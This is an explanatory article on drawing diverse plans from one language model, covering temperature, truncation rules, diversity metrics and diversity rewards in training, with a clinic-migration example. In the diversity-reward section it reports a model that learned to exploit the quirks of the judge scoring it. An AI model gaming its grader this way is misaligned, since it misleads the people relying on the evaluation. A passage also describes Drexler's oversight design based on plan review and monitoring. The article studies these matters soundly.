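# Getting Different Plans from One Language Model: Temperature, Diverse Decoding and Quality-Diversity Search

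## How one model produces a plan, and why anyone asks it for several

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People use such models to write essays, code and plans, such as plans for organising a trip, testing a drug, or moving a clinic's appointment records to a new computer system. A plan describes the steps for reaching a goal, in enough detail that someone could judge it or carry it out.

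A language model can return two different plans when given the same request twice. An engineer can increase the difference by making the model's word choices more random, using a procedure that penalises overlap between answers, or running an evolutionary search that rewards novelty. But a model can also produce many wordings of the same idea, so the value of the extra plans depends largely on whether any of them would work where the first one fails.

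### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". Given those words, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a simplified version with only four candidates, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network produces raw scores, called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

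A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same model with the same context produces the same text every time, and asking twice is pointless. Jurafsky and Martin add that this text tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws a token according to its probability, so "the" comes up in about a third of runs. Two independent runs would agree on the first token about 33% of the time, which is the sum of the squares of the four probabilities.

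Pure random sampling has a drawback too. A vocabulary contains many odd tokens, and although each is very unlikely, together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. Practical systems therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, most commonly with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities.

After each draw, the program appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "all", the most likely next token is "the", with probability 0.77. The loop stops when the model produces a special end-of-response token. A thousand-token plan therefore takes a thousand draws, each conditional on the request and everything already written, and the program has no separate step for choosing a plan.

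An early token can therefore determine what kind of plan follows. If the clinic's plan opens with "Over the weekend", the rest will probably describe a single overnight switch, whereas "Starting with the smallest department" will probably lead to a gradual move. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model faces a real choice like this. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work through problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of the next-token probabilities at more than a million positions. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one token is certain, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. It was below 0.01 at half the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth, which the researchers call forks. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" were typical at the forks. Making the draws less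 random at the forks alone lowered the model's scores much more than doing so at all the other positions.

Most of the uncertain positions have little to do with the main idea, though. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the groups that recurred across the most solutions as planning language ("let's try a different approach" is one of their examples). Most planning tokens were uncertain, but they made up fewer than 10% of uncertain tokens. Many of the others varied only the phrasing or the calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which the probability may be split between "company" and "company's", and the reasoning continues in the same way after either. A list of stock phrases is a rough way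 to find planning, and it would miss "starting with the smallest department", so the 10% figure may not carry over to other kinds of plan. Still, it suggests that adding randomness equally to every token will mostly change the wording.

### What post-training does to the choices

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Developers then post-train it, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in three stages. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces answers that a program can confirm are correct, as in mathematics. These stages make the model far more useful but also tend to concentrate its output on favoured answers. In the experiments in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode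 Collapse* (2026), the more closely a model fitted its instruction-tuning data, the less varied its output became.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training with verifiable rewards raises the total probability of a correct answer but leaves open how that probability is divided among the correct answers. A model that solves a problem by one method 90% of the time gets the same reward as a model that uses two methods 45% of the time each, so the reward does nothing to preserve the second method. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty cannot always keep the probability from concentrating on one strategy. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough, relative to the strength of the penalty, the optimum puts nearly all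 the probability on one strategy.

The narrowing is also easy to miss because wording can stay varied while meaning converges, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. Some of the lost variety, however, consisted of wrong answers.

### Why ask for more than one

If a model offers several plans, someone else can choose among them. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, based a design for advanced AI on separating planning from choosing, and called it the open agency model. People supply the goal as a prompt, perhaps with a budget and a sketch of what they want, and generative models return many candidate plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare the candidates and help people select one. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and spending limits,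 while independent monitoring guides revisions. The model is an alternative to a single agent that has its own goal, forms plans internally and acts on them.

Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but points out that people already use AI this way for small ones. In travel planning, for instance, the assistant suggests options, the traveller picks, and only the reservations are left to delegate.

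The safety argument is that a plan has to be written down before anything happens, so reviewers can read it and reject it if it is badly explained. Imperfect alignment of any one component then does less harm. Drexler stresses that his scheme divides roles, not systems, so one very capable model could in principle fill all of them. But a model that both writes and criticises the plans may overlook the same problem twice. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* partly addresses this by having multiple competing systems propose plans and humans, advised by AI, choose among them.

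Both versions require proposals that differ in ways that matter to the choice. Drexler largely takes this for granted, writing that generating diverse plans "is by nature a task for generative models". Sampling yields different texts, but they may be five wordings of the same plan, which would leave a critic with nothing to choose between.

The other reason to ask for several plans is that one may work where another fails. Researchers who test models on programming problems measure this benefit with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem has probability p of being correct, and the draws are independent, then all k fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

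$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time (p = 0.2), at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the metric in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random handful of k from that pool would contain no correct answer:

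$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose 2 out of 10 answers are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 answers, and 56 of them include only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

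The estimator assumes that every answer is an independent draw from the model's output distribution, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. Plain repeated sampling, or asking the same question several times with the same settings, meets that condition. But the answers may still vary little, because if the distribution puts nearly all its weight on one idea, most draws will return that idea.

In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) tested models of that year on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The best score was 41.4% with a single attempt per problem and 60.6% with 200 attempts. If the model had had even a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt, 200 attempts would have solved practically all of them. For most of the problems that stayed unsolved, the chance per attempt must therefore have been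 very close to zero.

A further experiment in the same paper suggests that a program's success depends mainly on the idea behind it. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write five short solution sketches for each of 75 problems that it solved only some of the time, then 25 programs from each sketch. Success rates for individual sketches moved towards 0% or 100%. Programs from the same sketch tended to succeed or fail together, so a bad sketch usually led to failures however many times the model tried.

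Suppose that one sketch in five is right and that a program succeeds exactly when its sketch is right. With five programs from five separately drawn sketches, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. With five programs from a single sketch, the chance is 20%, the same as with one program.

### Three plans for a clinic

The clinic has no test suite that could mark its plans right or wrong in advance. Its old system can export appointments to a file, and the new system can read that file. Here are three plans that a model might write:

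- Plan A switches overnight. Staff export the bookings on Friday evening, load them into the new system, and open on Monday with the old system turned off.
- Plan B moves one department at a time. Each department exports its bookings, loads them, and stops using the old system before the next one starts.
- Plan C runs both systems side by side for a month. Staff load the exported file into the new system, enter every change in both, and compare the two appointment lists each night.

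If asked again, the model may return plan A as a numbered checklist, with "migrate" in place of "transfer" and the email to staff placed before the backup. This is surface variety, meaning differences in wording, order or formatting between plans that share an approach. An approach is the main idea behind a plan, which stays the same when the plan is reworded. Plans A and B show approach-level variety because one is an overnight switch and the other is a gradual move.

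Suppose the export silently leaves out repeat appointments. Under plan A, patients who aren't listed in the new system start arriving on Monday. Under plan B, the same thing happens one department at a time. The damage is slower, and an alert manager might halt the move, but none of B's steps checks for missing bookings. Both plans work only if the exported file is complete. Plan C's first nightly comparison would reveal the gap while the old system still held the missing bookings.

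That makes C a failure-relevant alternative to A, meaning a plan that would still work in some situation where the preferred plan fails. If the export is complete but the new system freezes when the whole clinic logs in at once, B is also one, because it would expose the problem while most departments still had the old system. But C doubles the data entry, and if the licence for the old system runs out on Friday night, only A is possible.

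Plans that take different approaches can therefore still share a fault. The model could add one plan that moves records by doctor and another that moves them by month of appointment, and all four plans, counting A and B, would fail on the same incomplete file.

Plain repeated sampling may not turn up plan C at all. Suppose that 85% of the model's plans follow approach A, 12% follow B and 3% follow C. By the same arithmetic as pass@k, twenty samples have about a 46% chance of including at least one C. If post-training had cut C's share to 0.2%, that chance would be 4%, and even 300 samples would miss C more often than not. Without C, the clinic's manager would be choosing among many versions of A and some of B, none of which would show that the export might be incomplete.

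## Deciding what counts as a different plan

A clinic manager can read five plans and notice that two are the same plan in different words. With three hundred plans, a program has to do the comparing, and someone must first decide what it should compare. This decision comes before choosing a method for generating plans, because a measure that counts rewording as variety will give the highest score to whichever method rewords the most.

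Automated planning researchers faced this problem well before language models. Their programs search for a sequence of formally defined actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and can return several such sequences. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) compared plans by their actions, by the states they pass through, or by their causal links, each of which records that one action produces something a later action needs. Comparing actions is easiest but ignores the problem being solved. Comparing states requires a simulator, and comparing causal links requires a formal theory of the domain. Nguyen and colleagues wanted several plans partly so that a backup would be unlikely to fail at the same time as the first choice, but none of these comparisons measures that likelihood directly.

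General-purpose distances can also miss what the user cares about. In *Behaviour Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024) describe a user who wants rovers to collect soil, rock and image samples, and who cares about the order of collection and the number of rovers. They compared two sets of three plans each, the first with two combinations of order and rover number and the second with three. The first set still scored higher on a distance based on actions (0.81 versus 0.55) and on one based on states. Abdelwahed and colleagues instead have the user name the features that matter and then count distinct combinations, which works only if the user knows which features matter.

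What counts as different also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts requests into eight categories and defines meaningful difference separately for each. Stories can differ in plot, genre or setting, while solutions to a problem with one right answer can differ in strategy but should reach the same answer.

### Why wording is a poor guide

Mathematics is convenient for studying strategies because a program can check the answer and there are often several ways to reach it. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula share a strategy, even if one writes out every step and the other simplifies at once. A third solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) uses a different strategy.

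Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, turned this intuition into a definition. Two correct solutions to the same problem follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- structural definitions, meaning how the solution sets up the problem, for example by introducing an auxiliary function or by substituting directly
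- representational viewpoint, for example working with a figure's coordinates or with its geometric properties

Lee and colleagues tested whether people could apply the definition by asking 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees to label 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems. Two annotators labelled each pair independently. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even in mathematics, deciding whether two solutions differ is partly a matter of judgement.

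Two common automatic measures often contradicted these labels. Bigram distance is the share of distinct pairs of neighbouring words in two texts that appear in only one of them. Cosine distance compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Bigram distance can rate a reworded copy of a plan as more different from the original than a plan that takes another approach. Suppose the clinic's plan A is "export the bookings and load them into the new system on Friday", and plan B is "export the bookings and load them into the new system one department at a time". These sentences share 9 of their 16 distinct word pairs, so the distance between them is 7/16, or 0.44. If plan A is reworded as "on Friday transfer every appointment to the new system", it shares only 3 of 16 pairs with the original. That is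 a distance of 0.81, almost twice the distance between plans A and B.

Lee and colleagues traced the errors in real solutions to the same two causes. Correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the conditions, take the same first steps and format the answer similarly. On the median problem, the average word in a solution appeared in 61% of correct solutions. On problems with more shared text than that, both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart. Paraphrase caused the opposite error. When the researchers lightly reworded some solutions, for example by changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach ended up further apart than solutions with different ones.

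They then tested five measures, including one that counts distinct equations and one that uses a language model to break solutions into steps. Each measure was applied to two sets of four solutions and had to score the set with more approaches higher. The measures did well when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse when comparing two approaches with three, or three with four. The measures can therefore detect a set of near-copies, but are a poor guide to how much variety a method adds beyond that.

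### Counting approaches with a model judge

People cannot label many thousands of solutions, so Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2. The model receives a problem with several correct solutions and groups the solutions by approach. Early prompts produced too many groups, so in the final prompt the researchers told the model to merge solutions when in doubt and to ignore differences in notation, level of detail or verification steps.

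The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, and contradicted only 2 of the 64 on which both annotators had agreed. It therefore matched the researchers' ruling on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is worse than random guessing. The judge is reliable on clear cases, but a small difference between two counts may depend on how it labelled borderline pairs. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead, the counts changed somewhat but the conclusions held.

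With the solutions sorted, they estimated how many distinct approaches 16 correct solutions would contain. Suppose the judge has sorted M correct solutions to a problem, and that group i contains $n_i$ of them. The expected number of groups in a random handful of N solutions is

$$\text{cov@}N = \sum_i\left(1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right).$$

Each term is the chance that the handful includes at least one solution from group i. The formula is the pass@k estimator with "belongs to group i" in place of "is correct". Two base models, which had not gone through post-training, scored 2.30 (Qwen2.5-3B) and 1.96 (Qwen2.5-7B). The researchers had picked problems with at least three workable approaches, but 16 correct solutions used only about two approaches.

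A count like this gives a rare approach the same weight as a common one, as long as both turn up. The effective number of approaches takes their shares into account. It is the number of equally common approaches that would be as varied, and for shares $p_i$ it equals

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right).$$

The expression in brackets is entropy again, computed over approaches instead of tokens. Four approaches with 25% each give an effective number of 4. If three approaches have shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.202 + 0.078 = 0.375, and the effective number is $e^{0.375}$, or about 1.5. Sixteen independent draws with those shares would contain 2.0 distinct approaches on average, so the reported diversity depends on which of the two figures a researcher uses.

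Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, reported both numbers when they compared a standard training method with one that favours the less likely of the correct solutions. They drew eight correct solutions per problem from each trained model, so that a more accurate model would not get more chances to find a new approach. The number of distinct approaches rose from 2.31 with the standard method to 2.68 with theirs, and the effective number rose from 1.97 to 2.24. They grouped the solutions by embedding distance, using a cut-off tuned on pairs that people had labelled. This makes the grouping more credible than one based on raw distance, although researchers dispute how to set such cut-offs.

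The effective number does not depend on which approach is rare. It is about 1.6 for the clinic's shares of 85%, 12% and 3%. If plan C falls from 3% to 0.2% and plan A gains the difference, the effective number drops only to about 1.5, even though C is the only plan that would reveal the missing bookings.

### How many approaches models find on request

Repeated sampling shows which approaches a model favours, but the model may be able to produce others when asked. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of early 2026 80 American competition problems and asked for several distinct strategies for each. For comparison, they collected solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community, and sorted them into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem.

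In one problem, the task is to count the different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One human strategy is to split the count by the colour of the leftover cube and add 280, 420 and 560 to get 1,260. Another is to count towers of nine, since putting the leftover cube on top turns each tower of eight into exactly one tower of nine. GPT-5.4 started from all possible colourings and subtracted those that use too many cubes of some colour. The coders grouped this calculation with the first strategy. Other mathematicians might have kept it separate, which would have raised the number of distinct strategies.

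When asked for one solution, the models got 95% to 100% of the problems right. When asked for several strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 distinct valid ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. Gemini recovered 150 of the 217 human strategies and Claude 100. The shortfall was largest in geometry.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets a single response from each against the pooled work of many people. However, the problems and their solutions are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Together the four models recovered 175 of the human strategies and added 50 valid ones that were missing from the human set, for a total of 225. Repeated runs on 20 of the problems added fewer new strategies each time, raising the models' combined total from 144 to 167 with a second run and 177 with a third. After three runs, the best single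 model had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

### What happens when training rewards variety

If post-training narrows a model's output, developers could add a reward for variety. Lee and colleagues tested this on the two Qwen2.5 models. They first trained the models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. They then tried three methods that also reward surface variety, measured by distance between embeddings, low word overlap, or equations that appear in no other solution in the batch. They used GPT-5.2 to count the approaches.

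| Training reward | Approaches in 16 correct solutions, 3B model | Same, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Also embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Also low word overlap | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Also distinct equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every trained model was more accurate than its base model but used fewer approaches. When the researchers repeated the 3B training with three random seeds, none of the variety rewards clearly preserved more approaches than rewarding correct answers alone.

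The models trained for low word overlap or distinct equations still maintained their scores on those measures. For the model trained on word overlap, text variety increased between training steps 25 and 100, but 81% of the increase came from pairs of solutions with the same approach, so the model had mostly learned more ways to write the same solution.

An obvious remedy is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues added a cheaper judge, Qwen3.5-35B, to the 3B model's training loop. It grouped each batch of correct solutions by approach, and every solution in a group of size n earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight correct solutions earn a total bonus of 2.8 if the judge puts them all in one group, 4 if it splits them evenly into two, and 8 if it puts each in its own group. The 3B model therefore earns more from anything that makes the judge split a group, whether or not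 the approaches really differ.

After training, the Qwen judge counted 1.66 approaches, down 18% from 2.03. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, counted 1.43, down 38% from 2.30 and below its count after training on correct answers alone. GPT-5.2 therefore went from counting more approaches than Qwen to counting fewer, and the same happened with two other bonus formulas. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the quirks of the Qwen judge, which rewarded it. The evidence for exploitation is the disagreement between the judges, since Qwen's count also fell, and it comes from one small model.

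Other groups have had more success with similar rewards. Hu and colleagues also group solutions with a model judge, and give a correct solution a stronger learning signal if its group is small. With many attempts per problem, their version of Qwen2.5-7B generally solved more problems than a version trained on correctness alone. They also checked by hand how many known human methods appeared in 32 samples for each of 20 competition problems. The trained model covered more methods than the original on 4 problems and the same number on the other 16. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sets of solutions by multiplying average correctness by a judge's estimate of variety, and reports pass@k gains of up to 20%.

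Pass@k can rise just because each attempt has become more accurate, so the manual check is better evidence of new approaches. But that check covers few problems and compares the trained model only with the original, not with one trained on correctness. A judge's score is therefore weak evidence of variety once a model has been trained on it, and developers need a second judge or human readers to confirm the result. The same applies to any search that uses a judge to select plans.

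### When extra approaches help

Lee and colleagues also tested whether more approaches lead to more solved problems. They took a list of distinct approaches to each problem and had a model write several solutions using each approach. They then built sets of equal size from these solutions, covering one, two or four approaches. They chose the approaches in each set at random, so the average solution was equally good however many approaches a set covered.

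| Model | At least one of 16 correct, one approach | Same, four approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 89% |

Variety also helped when the final answer was the one that most solutions gave. With 16 solutions, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 65% to 72%.

GPT-5.2 had supplied the approaches in that experiment. When GPT-4o-mini generated the approaches itself, covering four instead of one raised its chance of at least one correct answer only from 84.6% to 86.7%. The choice of problems also favoured variety, because the researchers had kept only those that a small model could solve by at least three approaches. These were 0.7% of a set of school word problems and nearly half of an olympiad set.

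A further experiment showed that different approaches help when the model is able to carry them out. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to answer with three different approaches, and another to present a single approach in three formats. On problems where the model could follow the alternative approaches, the first copy was more accurate by 11.7 percentage points. On 30 problems where alternatives existed but the model could not follow them, its lead was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Likewise, a plan to keep the clinic's two systems synchronized with custom software is of little use if nobody there can write the software.

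### What correct solutions leave out

All these counts include only solutions that reached the right answer or that coders accepted as valid. The researchers discard the wrong ones before counting, although those could show whether different approaches fail on the same problems.

A model tends to repeat its confident mistakes across samples, and counting approaches only among correct answers misses this repetition. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took incorrect solutions from two small models, cut each one off just before a stretch where the model had been confident of its next words, and had the model continue from there 64 times. Only 7% of the 4B model's continuations and 3% of the 8B model's reached the right answer, compared with 16% for both when the researchers cut the same solutions off before an uncertain stretch.

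Counting approaches can overstate or understate how much the clinic's plans differ. If the overnight switch and the three gradual moves (by department, doctor or month) were equally common, the effective number of approaches would be 4, but the same incomplete file would make all four fail.

Suppose plan A also has staff check, before turning off the old system, that both systems hold the same number of bookings. The revised plan is still an overnight switch, and a judge with Lee and colleagues' instructions would probably group it with the original plan A, because those instructions exclude verification steps. That exclusion makes sense in mathematics, where checking an answer does not change the method, but in the clinic the check catches the fault.

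Comparing plans by their causal links, as Nguyen and colleagues did, comes closer to what the manager needs, because it would show that all four plans depend on the same exported file. It would not show which plans still work when that file is incomplete. To find that out, someone would have to test each plan with the same incomplete file.

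## Setting the temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens

Plain repeated sampling may never produce plan C, in which the clinic runs both systems for a month. The simplest thing to try is a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Most programs for running language models let the user set the temperature, and typical defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa (2026), *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*.

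### How temperature changes the odds

Temperature, written T, divides each token's logit $z_i$ before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

On the right, $p_i$ is the token's ordinary probability, at T = 1. This form is easy to calculate by hand by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most probable token, and as T approaches 0 the method becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, but no temperature changes their order.

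Suppose the first token of the clinic's plan commits the model to an approach. "Over" (as in "Over the weekend") leads to plan A and has probability 0.90. "Starting" leads to plan B and has probability 0.08, and "For" (as in "For the first month") leads to plan C and has probability 0.02. At T = 2 the power is ½, so the probabilities become their square roots, 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141. Dividing these by their sum, 1.373, gives new probabilities of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

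| Temperature | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | At least one C in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 66% |

If these were the only three tokens, a higher temperature would be an excellent way to find plan C.

### The tail of nonsense

At any given point in a text, tens of thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary make no sense. Suppose the clinic's prompt has 50,000 such tokens as possible continuations, each with a weight of $10^{-7}$, in addition to the three sensible ones. At T = 1, the 50,000 tokens together have 0.5% of the probability. At T = 1.5, each weight becomes $10^{-7/1.5}$, or about 0.00002, and their combined share rises to 47%. At T = 2, it is 92%.

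The tail also takes probability from plan C. Its probability is 2.0% at T = 1, peaks at about 3.8% near T = 1.35, and falls to 0.8% at T = 2. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, proved that this happens in a simplified model of text where only a few tokens are acceptable at each position. Raising the temperature may increase coverage of the acceptable texts at first, but eventually reduces it below its level at T = 1. They conclude that developers who want variety should train a model for coverage, then lower the temperature when they need precision.

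In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this "unreliable tail" of low-probability tokens for the gibberish that pure random sampling produced even at T = 1. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote "They say, 'Lunch, marge.'" when continuing a news story about talking unicorns.

Newer models fail in a similar way at higher temperatures. La Rosa ran thirteen small open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, without cutting off unlikely tokens. As T rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points, and the other seven lost at most 10. Many more of the six models' responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, while the number of completed wrong answers did not rise. Two responses that La Rosa prints start sensibly and then turn into strings of unrelated words. An engineer can watch for this without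 an answer key by counting the plans that hit the length limit or lack a required final part.

The problem is worse for longer outputs. If nonsense tokens had 0.5% of the probability at every position, a thousand-token plan would have a 0.7% chance of avoiding them. For a 90% chance, their average share would have to be about 0.01%. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on the exam but 30 on school mathematics problems, which take about half as many tokens to answer.

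If the model gives an approach almost no probability, sampling will rarely produce it at any temperature. Suppose the token that opens plan D has a weight of $10^{-6}$, ten times that of a nonsense token. Raising the temperature makes D more likely relative to plan A, but it raises the weights of the 50,000 nonsense tokens even more. D's probability peaks at about 0.006%, or one plan in 17,000, and at that temperature the nonsense tokens take more than four fifths of the probability. Even if a perfect filter removed all the nonsense tokens, the model would choose D for only about one plan in 1,400 at T = 2.

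### Where to cut

Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Three rules for choosing those tokens are in wide use:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. This works well if about the same number of tokens make sense at every position.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops once the total reaches p. It relies on sensible tokens always holding about the same share of the probability.
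- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. It relies on sensible tokens staying within that fraction of the favourite, and on nonsense falling below it.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because top-k keeps the same number of words in every context, even though hundreds may be suitable in one and only one or two in another. A small k makes the text bland where many words are suitable. A large k lets in nonsense where few are, and rescaling the probabilities of the kept words then makes that nonsense more likely than it was before the cutoff.

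Top-p has a similar weakness at high temperatures. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. In their example, a model completes a sentence saying that rainbows result from the "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" something. At T = 3, the probability of "light" fell from 98.3% to 34.4%, and top-p also admitted "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight". Nguyen and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1, although Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute the claim that min-p improves quality and variety in practice.

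The clinic's first token shows how differently the rules behave. The settings below are the ones La Rosa tested, and temperature comes before truncation.

| Rule | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 1.5 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | A, B, C and 37 nonsense tokens | the same 40 | the same 40 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | A and B | A, B, C and about 45,000 nonsense tokens | A, B, C and about 47,000 nonsense tokens |
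| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | A and B | A, B and C | A, B and C |

At T = 1, top-p removes plan C because A and B together have more than 95% of the probability. Min-p removes C because its token is 45 times less likely than A's, and the rule allows a factor of only 20. At T = 2, C's token is only 6.7 times less likely than A's, so min-p keeps C and still excludes all the nonsense. Top-k always keeps C, but it also keeps 37 nonsense tokens, whose total probability at T = 2 is 0.8%, which is too much for a long plan.

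The order of the two operations therefore matters. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates before it applies temperature unless the user changes the order. In that order, top-p and min-p with these settings would remove C at every temperature. Setting T = 2 would then give plan A 77% and plan B 23%, and no plan would open with "For", however many were sampled. But truncating first protects coherence. At T = 1.3, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's exam score under top-p from 16% to 38% in La Rosa's tests. Anyone who raises the temperature to find rare approaches should check which order the program uses and whether it applies other truncation rules by default.

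Some newer rules try to separate the two effects of temperature. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that temperature should vary the choice among plausible tokens without letting in implausible ones. Their rule sorts the tokens by logit, divides each drop between neighbors by its rank so that drops near the top of the list count most, and cuts the list at the largest result. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so the cut falls in the same place at any temperature. In the clinic example, it falls just after plan C. On school mathematics problems at T = 3, Llama-3-8B answered 76% correctly with this rule, compared with 29% under min-p and 2.5% under top-p.

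*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the threshold at the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws agree. This rule has no parameter to set, but for the clinic it would keep only plan A at both T = 1 and T = 1.5, so a rule that is very good at excluding nonsense can also exclude the plan the clinic needs.

### One temperature for a thousand choices

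Temperature applies to every token, but only a few tokens determine the plan's approach. If the clinic's plans resemble the solutions in the studies by Wang, Yu and colleagues and by Wang, Xu and colleagues, a thousand-token plan has about 200 positions where the next token is uncertain, and fewer than 20 of those determine the approach.

Suppose a plan contains one choice of approach, with the probabilities above, and 200 choices between two wordings, each split 70% to 30%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lifts the chance of the less likely wording from 30% to 36%, which adds about 12 changes of wording per plan. It also lifts the chance of choosing something other than plan A from 10% to 22%, which adds an average of 0.12 changes of approach per plan, or about one for every hundred changes of wording. Two plans sampled at the higher temperature can therefore look very different and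 still both describe an overnight switch.

Random choices also do most of their damage at a few positions in the text. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B adds up the cost of sports equipment and reaches the words "So the cleats cost". The model goes on to the right answer if the next token is "20", but to a wrong one if it is "30". To find such positions, they tried several likely next tokens at each point in a correct solution and let the model finish greedily from each one. They then trained a small classifier to recognise risky positions from the network's internal activity, and switched to greedy decoding wherever it predicted a risk.

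At high temperatures, this gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p alone. Variety was measured by counting distinct word sequences in correct solutions, so the gain may be mostly in wording.

For planning, an engineer could do the reverse and raise the temperature only where the plan commits to an approach. If the clinic's first token were sampled at T = 2 with min-p, and later tokens at a low temperature, 10% of the plans would start with plan C, and the high temperature would not add nonsense to the text that follows. Finding the right token is difficult because a model may open with a heading or a remark about the request and only commit to an approach several sentences later.

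### Measuring the trade-off

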